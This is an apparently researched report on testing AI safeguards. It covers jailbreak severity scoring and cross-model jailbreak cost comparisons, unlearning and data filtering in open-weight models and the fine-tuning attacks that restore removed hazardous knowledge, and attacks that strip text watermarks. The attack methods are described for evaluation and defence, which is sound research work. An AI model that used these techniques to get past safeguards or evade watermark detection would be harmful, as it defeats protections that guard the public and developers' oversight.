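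To support this, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that these particular outputs gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced something more dangerous on a harder target. Anthropic also ran the comparisons itself and had a large stake in the result. It reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong.

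Anthropic also argued that if one narrow bypass justified recalling a model, no developer could release anything, because every safeguard in use has such weaknesses. That seems right, but the claim of "no universal jailbreak" had not specified how many lesser jailbreaks the government should expect, or how serious one would have to be before Anthropic itself would withdraw the model.

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, but its new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity. By then OpenAI had limited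 GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly over similar concerns.

Soon after the relaunch, Anthropic published its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each step up is several times more serious than the last. Four scores go into the rating:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
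- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to mount an attack, for someone who already has the technique.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique in the first place.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. The one exception is that if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak rates 0, no matter how broad or easy it is. The Amazon finding would apparently rate 0, based on Anthropic's account of it. Ferreira reports that the Frontier Model Forum's November proposal is modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security specialists use for software vulnerabilities.

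The rule about capability gain counts other companies' AI models among the tools already available, so a jailbreak of a well-defended model is less severe on this scale when a rival model of similar ability is easy to break. This makes sense as a measure of added harm, but it also means one developer's severity ratings depend on how well its competitors defend their models.

### Four models under the same attacks

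FAR.AI's comparison in July 2026 found very large differences between the competitors. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

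Running every combination in full would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each one on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they retested it on 24 others. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and applied the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak to those results.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak found by random search |
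|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert had not tailored their combinations to a particular model.

Both dollar figures are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to be confident that it works, so FAR.AI also modelled an attacker who screens candidates on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success. This attacker would spend $102 to $206 to find a jailbreak for a single domain on Grok 4.5, and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Biology is the exception, because random search found no universal jailbreak there on any model.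 The "under $300" figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is therefore a little low for this attacker, but the difference is too small to be reassuring.

The estimate of more than $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the same model. Leaving aside a correction for near-duplicates, it is:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

If no candidate has worked, the last factor can't be estimated directly, so FAR.AI uses the 3/n rule. Zero successes among 1,000 random candidates are compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.3%, so an attacker should expect to test at least 333 candidates. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing each candidate gives the $14,200.

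The $14,200 figure is a bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker would pay less. If 0.3% of candidates worked, an attacker who tried 100, for about $4,300, would have a 26% chance of success. FAR.AI gives the same figure for every combination of model and domain in which it found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. The figure therefore depends more on how long FAR.AI searched than on how well Fable 5 resists attack. A search twice as long with the same result would have roughly doubled it.

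The counts are probably too low, because the grader missed 23.6% of the real successes in a set of 600 replies labelled by people. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the 75% threshold. In biology, the grader missed a third of successes, so on the same assumption even a jailbreak that worked on every request would usually fail. The misses can't have been quite that even, because FAR.AI recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. The undercount matters less for the two strong developers, because FAR.AI's staff labelled 200 replies from earlier Claude and OpenAI models and found no real successes after rechecking the disputed ones.

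A more important limit is that FAR.AI deliberately left out every attack that adjusts to the target's responses, and named UK AISI's February attack as an example. Its $14,200 figure is therefore compatible with UK AISI's $330, because the two concern different systems and very different attackers. The omission also favours the strongest models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* had tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in June, and its online summary, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), reports that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes, while fixed disguises had almost stopped working.

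### Discovery cost and reuse cost

The dollar and hour figures so far mix the cost of finding a working jailbreak (discovery cost) with the cost of using one that somebody else has found (reuse cost). If discovery costs D, each use costs R, and N people share the jailbreak, the average cost is D/N + R. If the months of research behind UK AISI's attack cost $100,000 (an invented figure) and a thousand people shared the jailbreak, the discovery cost would average $100 each. In practice the novices may pay none of it, because the jailbreak may come from an academic who published the technique or a hobbyist showing off.

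What the finder shares also matters. Most people couldn't use UK AISI's method from a description, since a specialist needed weeks and help. But a novice could copy the finished jailbreak, which works on questions it wasn't developed for. UK AISI released no code or jailbreak text and withheld some details of the method. If a finished jailbreak leaked, the developer could block that text, but someone with the method could produce another for a few hundred dollars.

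Anthropic's severity scale scores ease of weaponisation, which concerns reuse, separately from discoverability, which concerns access to the technique. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret can therefore score zero on discoverability and still have the top score for ease of weaponisation. If its total score is low, that may depend on the researcher continuing to keep it secret.

Published jailbreaks become less effective over time. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work badly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they adapted the underlying ideas instead. This adds only a little to the effort of reusing a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that a person could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes of searching.

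Reusing an attack can take even less effort. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a FAR.AI test from November of a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for harmful help. When the testers used the same short piece of text each time, it complied with up to 99.4% of requests. A developer who had tested only direct requests could truthfully have reported a 99.7% refusal rate.

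Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker comes close to measuring reuse directly because its attacks come from those competitions. It reports the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help. For chemical weapons in November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded independently, someone with 50 such attacks would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from GPT-6.2 Astra and about a 95% chance from Gemini 4 Neon.

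## Removing dangerous knowledge from models whose weights are public

Classifiers like Fable 5's can't protect an open-weight model, because users can often remove them and cheaply train away the model's refusals, as UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains. Lasting protection for these models therefore has to be in the weights. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model (unlearning) or filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists data filtering among five current practices against extreme misuse.

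### How unlearning works and how testers score it

Unlearning is a short extra round of training on two collections of text. The forget set covers the knowledge to remove, and the retain set is ordinary text. Training adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

total penalty = forget penalty + λ × retain penalty

The forget penalty is large while the model still processes the forget set as it used to. The retain penalty grows when the model's ordinary abilities get worse, and λ sets that penalty's weight. Methods differ mainly in the forget penalty.

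RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), from 2024, changes the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it reads. For text in the forget set, the penalty is the distance between the internal state and a random target:

RMU forget penalty = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖²

Here h(x) is the internal state at a chosen layer, u is a random direction, and c is a scaling factor. After training, text about a dangerous pathogen produces a meaningless state at that layer, which gives the later layers little usable information.

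NPO (negative preference optimisation), also from 2024, changes the model's outputs. It makes the text in the forget set less probable than it was under the original model. Earlier methods pushed this probability down without limit, which tended to wreck the model, so NPO weakens the push as it succeeds. If r is the new probability of a passage divided by its original probability, the strength of the push is proportional to:

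2 / (1 + r^(−β))

This equals 1 at the start, when r is 1. With β set to 0.1, it has fallen to 0.18 by the time the passage is ten billion times less likely. (That is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of all its words.)

The usual test of success is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish in a test. Each has four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%. Its score on general tests such as MMLU should stay the same. The WMDP paper also introduced RMU, and reported that it lowered WMDP scores while largely preserving general abilities. The main claim for NPO was that it could unlearn without the collapse that earlier methods caused.

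*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve unlearning methods, mainly on a small Llama 3 model. RMU lowered the WMDP biology score to 27% and NPO lowered it to 28%, but the MMLU score was 60% after RMU and only 46% after NPO.

A low multiple-choice score can mean that the knowledge is gone, that the model now ranks the options differently, or that the model is broken. Fan and colleagues therefore also had the models answer in their own words, and used another model to judge whether each reply contained the correct answer. The original model succeeded on 70% of questions, RMU on 16% and NPO on 2%, but much of NPO's low score came from damage to the model's ability to write at all. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, NPO scored 0% on school mathematics problems and RMU scored 90%. Their MMLU scores on that model were similar, at 72% and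 76%, so a tester who used only multiple-choice questions would have missed the damage.

### A ladder of attackers

All these scores are for a model that nobody has tampered with. People who have the weights can do much more than ask the model questions, and what they can do depends on their other resources.

| Attack | What it requires | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A way to send the model text | Anyone |
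| Compressing the model | The weights | A hobbyist who wants it to run on a laptop |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | The weights, some computing power and any data | A company adapting the model to its own work |
| Fine-tuning on related text | The same, with text on the removed subject | Someone who wants the knowledge back |
| Matching the original's internal states | The same, with the original model | Someone who has the version from before unlearning |

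These two rows also cover accidents, because people may compress or adapt a model without meaning to defeat its safeguards. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "safety regime", where the aim is preventing accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers. A method good enough for the safety regime can be useless against motivated attackers.

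The human red teamers in the 2024 multi-turn study recovered biosecurity knowledge from unlearned models by prompting alone. Fan and colleagues used automated jailbreaks and found that NPO and related methods generally resisted them better than RMU, possibly because these methods left the models writing badly, which made it hard to get answers from them. Methods that resisted these jailbreaks also tended to resist fine-tuning on related text.

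Compression stores each weight with less precision. Cutting the weights to four bits left NPO's WMDP score at 28% and moved RMU's from 27% to 26%. On a different benchmark, where the aim was to forget the contents of particular books, the same compression raised NPO's score on the material it was meant to forget from 2.1 to 30.3. Evidence that one kind of material stays forgotten after compression is therefore only weak evidence that another kind will.

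**Fine-tuning on unrelated text.** In 2024, Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, reported that fine-tuning on about ten unrelated examples brought back most of the hazardous knowledge that RMU was supposed to have removed. Fan and colleagues later found RMU much sturdier. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B separately on mathematics problems and on two collections of language exercises, and then repeated the WMDP test:

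| WMDP score on Qwen2.5-14B | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 32% | 36% |
| After compression | 29% | 36% |
| After fine-tuning on unrelated text | 32–36% | 53–70% |
| After fine-tuning on related text | 79% | 69% |

RMU does clearly better than NPO against an attacker who fine-tunes on unrelated text, but ten points worse against one who has related text. A developer choosing the more robust method therefore has to decide first which attacker matters. NPO may be weak against unrelated text because of the damage it does to the model. If the model can no longer answer any questions, training that repairs this general ability could also restore the dangerous answers. Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

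The newer result for RMU doesn't invalidate the older one. The models and training data were different, and Fan and colleagues used only one learning rate and one number of steps, so their attack was fairly weak.

**Fine-tuning on related text.** Here it is hard to tell whether the attacker has recovered knowledge that was still in the weights or has taught it to the model again. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned on the forget set itself, so their 79% and 69% could include both. Deeb and Roger had designed a test to separate the two in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They unlearned a whole set of facts, fine-tuned the model on some of them, and tested it on others that it could not infer from the first group. If the model gets these other facts right, the knowledge must still have been there. The attack recovered 88% of the accuracy that models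 had before unlearning. (Guessing alone gives a model some of that accuracy, so the share of the lost accuracy that came back was somewhat smaller.)

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated this test on Llama 3.1 8B, with 80% of the facts for the attacker and 20% held back. The share of lost accuracy that the attacker recovers is:

(score after attack − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

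For WMDP biology, RMU's score rose from 26.7% to 49.8%, a recovery of 62% of the gap to the original model's 64.0%. For NPO the recovery was 107%, so the attacked model scored slightly higher than the original. In cybersecurity, the recoveries were 90% for RMU and 99% for NPO. RMU therefore did better than NPO against related text here, the reverse of the result on Qwen2.5-14B. The ranking can depend on the model, the data and the scoring even when the kind of attacker stays the same.

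The tests are also small. The biology set had 144 questions, so the held-back fifth was about 29, and the 17-point gap between the two attacked models is about five questions.

### An attacker who tunes the learning rate

In fine-tuning, the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. A rate that is too low barely changes the model, and one that is too high breaks it. Attackers can try several rates and keep whichever works, but a tester who tries only one may conclude that a defence is strong when the attack was badly tuned.

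Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate against ten published defences and counted the training steps needed to raise the WMDP biology score above 60%. Some of their results were:

| Model | Score before the attack | Steps at the lowest rate | Steps at a medium rate | Steps at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unprotected | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached in 510 | 30 | 23 |
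| NPO | 28% | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached in 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance (filtered data) | 41% | Not tested | Not reached in 510 | 126 |

TAR is a version of RMU designed to resist tampering. At the lowest learning rate it appeared to work very well, since 510 training steps raised its score only from 29% to 31%. At the higher rates it lasted 66 steps. None of the ten defences held up at every learning rate.

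The most useful comparison is with the unprotected model. It began at 48% accuracy, so the attacker had to teach it something to reach 60%, which took 10 steps at the highest rate. Unlearning with RMU had lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points, and the attacker then needed 23 steps to reach 60%, 13 more than without it.

Rosati and colleagues then built their own defence, SpecDef, which makes the model unstable when anyone tries to train it. SpecDef barely affects ordinary use, and once the defence was strong enough, fine-tuning failed at every learning rate they tested. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people want open weights.

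Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on SpecDef and a broad class of similar defences. An attacker who understands the defence can restore normal training by making the model larger, and the computation needed grows only in proportion to the model's size. In a trial on a very small model with the strongest setting, the attack made the model about ten times larger, but each training step took only 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. They concluded that such defences could deter attackers with little skill or money, but would not stop a state with a weapons programme.

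### Making the changes harder to reverse

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why so little fine-tuning undoes unlearning. A model's internal states vary a great deal along a few directions, which many different texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. Unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, and fine-tuning quickly restores them. In a simplified mathematical model of the process, the share of the change that the attacker reverses along direction k after T training steps is:

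recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the internal states along that direction, and c is a constant. Suppose a dominant direction has a hundred times the variance of a minor one (an invented ratio). When the attacker has reversed 99% of the change along the dominant direction, they have reversed less than 5% of the change along the minor one.

This suggests putting the changes into the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU (minor component unlearning), is added to other unlearning methods. It removes the dominant directions from the calculation of the forget penalty, so that training has to work on the rest. Adding it to RMU alone lowered the cybersecurity score after the attack only from 54.6% to 53.9%. It worked well when added to MLP Breaking, which disrupts the outputs of certain layers, together with CIR, a filter that keeps the weight changes away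 from widely shared features.

| Method | Cybersecurity: lost accuracy recovered | Biology: lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 90% | 62% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 45% | 18% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 18% | 9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 7% | 14% |

MCU is a clear improvement over MLP Breaking with CIR, but less clearly one over SAM, an older technique for making unlearning more robust. SAM did better than MCU on cybersecurity and worse on biology, and there were so few held-back questions that a single one could account for much of the difference.

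The last attacker on the ladder has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its internal states. Against this attacker, a simple older method called gradient ascent failed completely, and the model's cybersecurity score returned to 58.6%, slightly above the original model's 57.6%. With MCU, the score rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%.

Xiao and colleagues call this a strictly stronger threat than ordinary fine-tuning because the attacker has more access. But against MCU on cybersecurity, it did less damage than the ordinary attack, which reached 31.6%. More access therefore doesn't guarantee a more damaging attack, and the claim for MCU has to be based on whichever attack did the most damage. Someone who already has the original model has no need to attack the unlearned one, so the test is best understood as a way of adding safety margin.

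MCU has not yet been tested against the kind of attacker that defeated the earlier methods. Xiao and colleagues gave the attacker 100 passes over the biology and cybersecurity data and kept the best average score from any point in that training, but their protocol lists no search over learning rates.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three depths of removal. A method may suppress only the model's answers, weaken the internal traces of the knowledge, or achieve true forgetting, which would leave the model equivalent to one retrained without the data to be forgotten. They argue that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, and find that no method they reviewed achieves it.

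Filtering the training data reaches that standard directly, to the extent that the filter catches everything, but the developer has to decide what to remove before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material on biological threats out of the data and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), over ten times what earlier defences had withstood. The models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection against a user who already has the right documents.

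Rosati and colleagues' attack on a Deep Ignorance model took far fewer steps, 126 at the highest learning rate. The two figures are hard to compare because the amount of text in a step can vary widely and the studies set different thresholds for success. Even so, the original figure can't be treated as the minimum every attacker needs. Filtering still did better than the other earlier defences in Rosati and colleagues' test. At the highest learning rate, it took about twice as many steps to defeat as TAR.

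*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at UK AISI and elsewhere, estimated the cost in dollars of undoing a filter. The researchers studied ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models did worse on several tasks involving viral proteins, such as predicting the effects of mutations, and about as well on other proteins. The drop in performance was concentrated in viruses that infect humans, where a safeguard should have its effect, and it grew with model size.

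Fine-tuning on the removed virus families then restored the lost performance. Larger models cost more to restore, but even the largest took about $80 of time on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. According to the abstract, filtering is "not durable" against an attacker with modest computing resources and the relevant data. In its summary, UK AISI describes filtering more mildly as "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", and notes that some developers have cited filtering as a reason that releasing their weights is acceptable. For models like these, that argument would hold only if attackers faced some other obstacle, such as difficulty getting the data.

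The result may not apply to large language models. Protein models are much smaller, and relearning a list of sequences is a more clearly defined task than relearning the scattered, partly practical knowledge needed to make a weapon. The $80 figure also excludes the attacker's skill, the data and any failed attempts, though twenty failed runs at that price would add only $1,600.

### A claim that nobody can withdraw

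Anthropic could withdraw and patch Fable 5 because it hosted the model. Hosting also makes unlearning easier to maintain. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning weakened their unlearning method, as it does other methods, but that the developer could often restore the effect with little compute by reapplying the same stored change to the weights. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could do this after every job.

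When a safety claim about a hosted model expires, the developer can retest the model, patch it or shut it down. An expiry condition is much less useful for released weights, because the developer cannot change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. It can only warn people and take the expired claim into account when deciding about the next model. The original claim therefore has to hold against every later attacker, including those who use methods and AI tools that did not exist when the weights were released. No red team can test against these in advance, so the developer needs a wide safety margin at release.

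Attack success rate is a poor measure for safety claims about models with public weights, because anyone with the weights can try as often as they like, in private, without risking an account ban. A more informative measure is how much computing power, data and skilled work it takes to retrain the dangerous ability to a stated level. The claim should also include how widely testers searched for attacks that need fewer resources. For example, TAR appeared to resist 510 steps of retraining, but this fell to 66 steps with a different learning rate.

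Retraining cost also has a ceiling. Perfect removal would produce a model that had never seen the material, and an attacker could still train that model on it. No removal method can cost the attacker more than that, unless it also makes the model harder to train, as SpecDef does. The filtered protein models had never seen the viral families, so the $80 is roughly the ceiling for those models and that data.

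The attacker can also leave the protected model alone and use something else:

attacker's cost = the lowest of: restoring the protected model, teaching the material to another open model, or building a new model

The developer controls only the first of these. If another company releases an equally capable model without filtering, the safeguard on the original model adds almost nothing. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch, which is reasonable for large language models today but may not remain so for specialised biological tools. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), UK AISI describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information, and expects the agents to get better at it. As they do, the cost of building a replacement will fall, even if nobody finds a better attack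 on the original model.

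## Watermarks and the judge of text quality

Once a model's text leaves the developer's servers, anyone can copy it, edit it and pass it on, so the developer has no more control over it than over released weights. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets the developer recognise the text later. The safety claim is that nobody can remove the pattern without making the text noticeably worse. The attacker needs a judge of text quality as much as the tester does, because an attacker who can't tell good text from bad may remove the watermark and end up with useless text.

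### A pattern in the choice of words

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023. It uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before each new token. The model then slightly favours green tokens. Readers see ordinary prose, but someone with the key can count the green tokens.

If half the vocabulary is green each time, about half the tokens in a person's writing will be green by chance. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

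z = (green tokens found − green tokens expected) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary that is green. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the expected number of green tokens is 100 and the denominator is √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130 green tokens, z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Text without the watermark would score that high about once in 90,000 times.

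An attacker who replaces a token gives it a fresh colour, which is green half the time. (The next token's colour may change too, because its green list depends on what came before.) If a share r of the tokens get fresh colours, z falls on average to (1 − r) times its old value. How much an attacker has to change therefore depends on the length of the text and on the score at which the detector raises an alarm. If 65% of the tokens start out green, as in the example, the shares are:

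| Alarm threshold | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | Share to recolour, 200 tokens | Share to recolour, 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1.64 | 5% | 61% | 81% |
| z = 2.33 | 1% | 45% | 73% |
| z = 4 | 0.003% | 6% | 53% |

A university that checks thousands of essays can't accept a 1% rate of false accusations, so it needs a high detection threshold. A little editing is then enough to hide the watermark in a short text. A removal rate means little unless the tester also reports the threshold and the length of the text.

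Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a key and the last few words determine the choice among plausible next words, in place of a random number. This doesn't make any particular word consistently more likely, and the detector has to add up weak evidence over many choices. Text provides no evidence where only one next word is right, as in a sum or much program code.

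### Why a perfect judge defeats every watermark

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark resists a stated set of changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits, while no attacker with realistic computing power can remove a strong one without a significant loss of quality. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions, even if the key stays secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme the developer uses.

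The attacker starts with a watermarked answer and makes a small random edit. A judge then compares the edited answer with the original. If the edited answer is at least as good, the attacker keeps it; otherwise the attacker discards the edit and tries another. The meaning may drift, since the attacker doesn't need a paraphrase. For example, a student with a watermarked essay only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

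The proof treats every possible answer as a point on a vast map, with a link wherever one edit leads from one answer to another. The attacker wanders at random over the part of the map where the answers are good enough. For this to work, the proof needs several things to be true:

- The attacker has a judge that scores quality correctly.
- A random edit preserves quality with at least some fixed probability, written ε_pert. It can be low. If one edit in five preserves quality, the attacker needs about five tries per step.
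- The good answers form a connected graph, so that the walk can get from any of them to any other without passing through a bad one. (The walk also must not cycle in a fixed rhythm.)

After enough steps, the starting answer has almost no effect on where the walk ends. The chance of ending at a particular answer then depends on the editing tool and the quality threshold, neither of which depends on the secret key. The detector therefore flags the final answer about as often as it flags unmarked text. If that false-positive rate is ε_pos, the attacker escapes detection with probability close to 1 − ε_pos.

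The simpler version of the theorem guarantees the attacker a success rate of about (1 − ε_pos)/2, where ε_pos is the false-positive rate, so a 10% false-positive rate gives 45%. The simpler version falls short of 1 − ε_pos because it assumes a connected graph only for answers of at least median quality. A fuller version extends the assumption to weaker answers and guarantees a rate as close to 1 − ε_pos as desired. The number of edits the attacker must try is at most proportional to t_max/ε_pert, where t_max is the longest mixing time, the number of steps until the walk's position is nearly independent of its starting point.

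The theorem is a practical threat only if mixing is fast. A standard bound is:

mixing time ≤ constant × 1/(1 − g) × log(1/(π_min × ε))

g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the walk's matrix of step probabilities. It measures how much of the starting point's influence can survive each step. That influence fades within dozens of steps if g is 0.9 and takes about a thousand times as long to fade if g is 0.9999. π_min is the long-run probability of the least likely answer, and ε is how much of the starting point's influence the attacker will tolerate.

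The number of possible answers matters less than one might expect, because it enters through a logarithm. If each of 200 words had ten acceptable options, there would be 10^200 answers, but for an ε of 1% the logarithm would be only about 465. With g at 0.99, the bound would be 46,500 steps times the constant. With g at 0.9999 it would be 4.65 million. (These values of g are invented, and nobody can compute the real one for a graph this large.)

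Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on a small Llama 2 model. For the green-list scheme, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just under the 5% threshold, and GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts. They had chosen the number of steps to bring the average below the threshold, so many texts probably still scored above it. But the editing model was far too weak to write comparable text by itself. When it tried, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked answer in all 40 comparisons.

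### The Sandcastles experiment

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. They used a larger Llama model, three watermarks and seven ways of editing, from swapping single words to paraphrasing whole documents.

To test mixing, researchers took two answers to the same prompt and repeatedly edited one of them, making up to 1,000 single-word edits or 100 whole-document edits. A language model then had to identify which answer the edited text came from. If the edits had removed all trace of the starting answer, the model could only have guessed. Llama failed in 53 of 4,555 tests, GPT-4o resolved all but four of those, and a reasoning model resolved the last four, so every edited text could still be traced to its original.

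This is strong evidence that the walks had not mixed, but weaker evidence that the watermark survives. A text can keep the plot and argument that make it traceable while losing the word choices that carry the watermark. Full mixing is enough to remove a watermark, but it often isn't necessary. In the same study, sentence-by-sentence editing removed one of the watermarks, SIR, 75% of the time.

The automated judges were less accurate than the theorem requires. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected human verdicts on 795 edited texts and compared them with those of automated judges. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, and a perfect judge scores 100%. That judge cost too much to use at every step, so the attacks used a cheaper one with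 an F1 of 69.8%.

Small errors matter a great deal in an attack with many steps. If each accepted edit had a 1% chance of doing lasting damage, 78% of texts would be damaged after 150 edits. If the chance were 0.1%, only 14% would be. (Both rates are invented.)

With this judge, the attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time, averaged over all combinations of watermark and editing method. Ten volunteers then compared a sample of the successful results with the originals and found about 60% of the edited texts worse. The success rate fell to 10.5% when only texts that kept their quality were counted as successes.

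But an attacker would use the best editing method for each watermark rather than an average one. The best methods succeeded 18%, 23% and 49% of the time after human review. These estimates are rough because the volunteers saw at most 20 texts for each combination. An attacker with a detector could also do better by stopping when the watermark was weakest. That would have raised the average removal rate before human review from 26% to 36%.

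Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that the good answers form a connected graph. They give the example of a story prompt to which both *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would be good answers. Turning one into the other by small edits would produce incoherent mixtures of the two along the way, and a strict judge would reject them. The good answers may therefore form disconnected groups. This is a fair objection to the theorem's assumption, but an attacker may find unmarked text without leaving the group they start in.

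*Disappearing Ink* (2025) raises a different objection for program code. It argues that no judge can check, for every program, whether it does what its prompt describes, because the general problem is undecidable. But an attacker doesn't need a judge that works for every program, and the same paper breaks a common family of code watermarks with an attack that doesn't rely on such a judge.

The theorem and the experiment are compatible because they concern attackers of different strength. Zhang and colleagues proved what an attacker could do with an ideal judge and enough steps, while Harel-Canada and colleagues measured what attackers achieved with the affordable judges of early 2025 and at most 1,000 steps. Harel-Canada and colleagues also noted that cheap reasoning models could make judges accurate enough for the attack, which comes close to stating when their own result would expire.

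### Attackers who rewrite the text in one pass

The experiment was reassuring only about attacks that make many small edits. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas had already trained small open-weight models to rewrite a whole text at once (*Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, 2024). Their attacker knew how the watermark worked but had no key, no access to the detector and no sample of the developer's watermarked text.

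The trained models evaded detection at least 96% of the time against each of four watermarks, and at least 94% of the time against watermarks they had not trained on. Training took less than seven hours on one data-centre chip and cost under $10. Against one of these watermarks, simple edits such as swapping synonyms had worked less than 20% of the time, and the same small model without the training had worked 62% of the time. A developer who tested only the simple edits could have reported that this watermark was robust.

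Rewriting in one pass also avoids the build-up of small errors. That build-up probably helps explain why most of the successful removals in Sandcastles left the text worse. The attacker uses the judge during training, to teach the model which rewrites are good, so a wrong verdict doesn't add to the damage from a hundred earlier ones. But Diaa and colleagues measured quality with language models, which they call "imperfect and noisy" judges, and without human review. Their 96% is therefore comparable with the 26% in Sandcastles, not the 10%.

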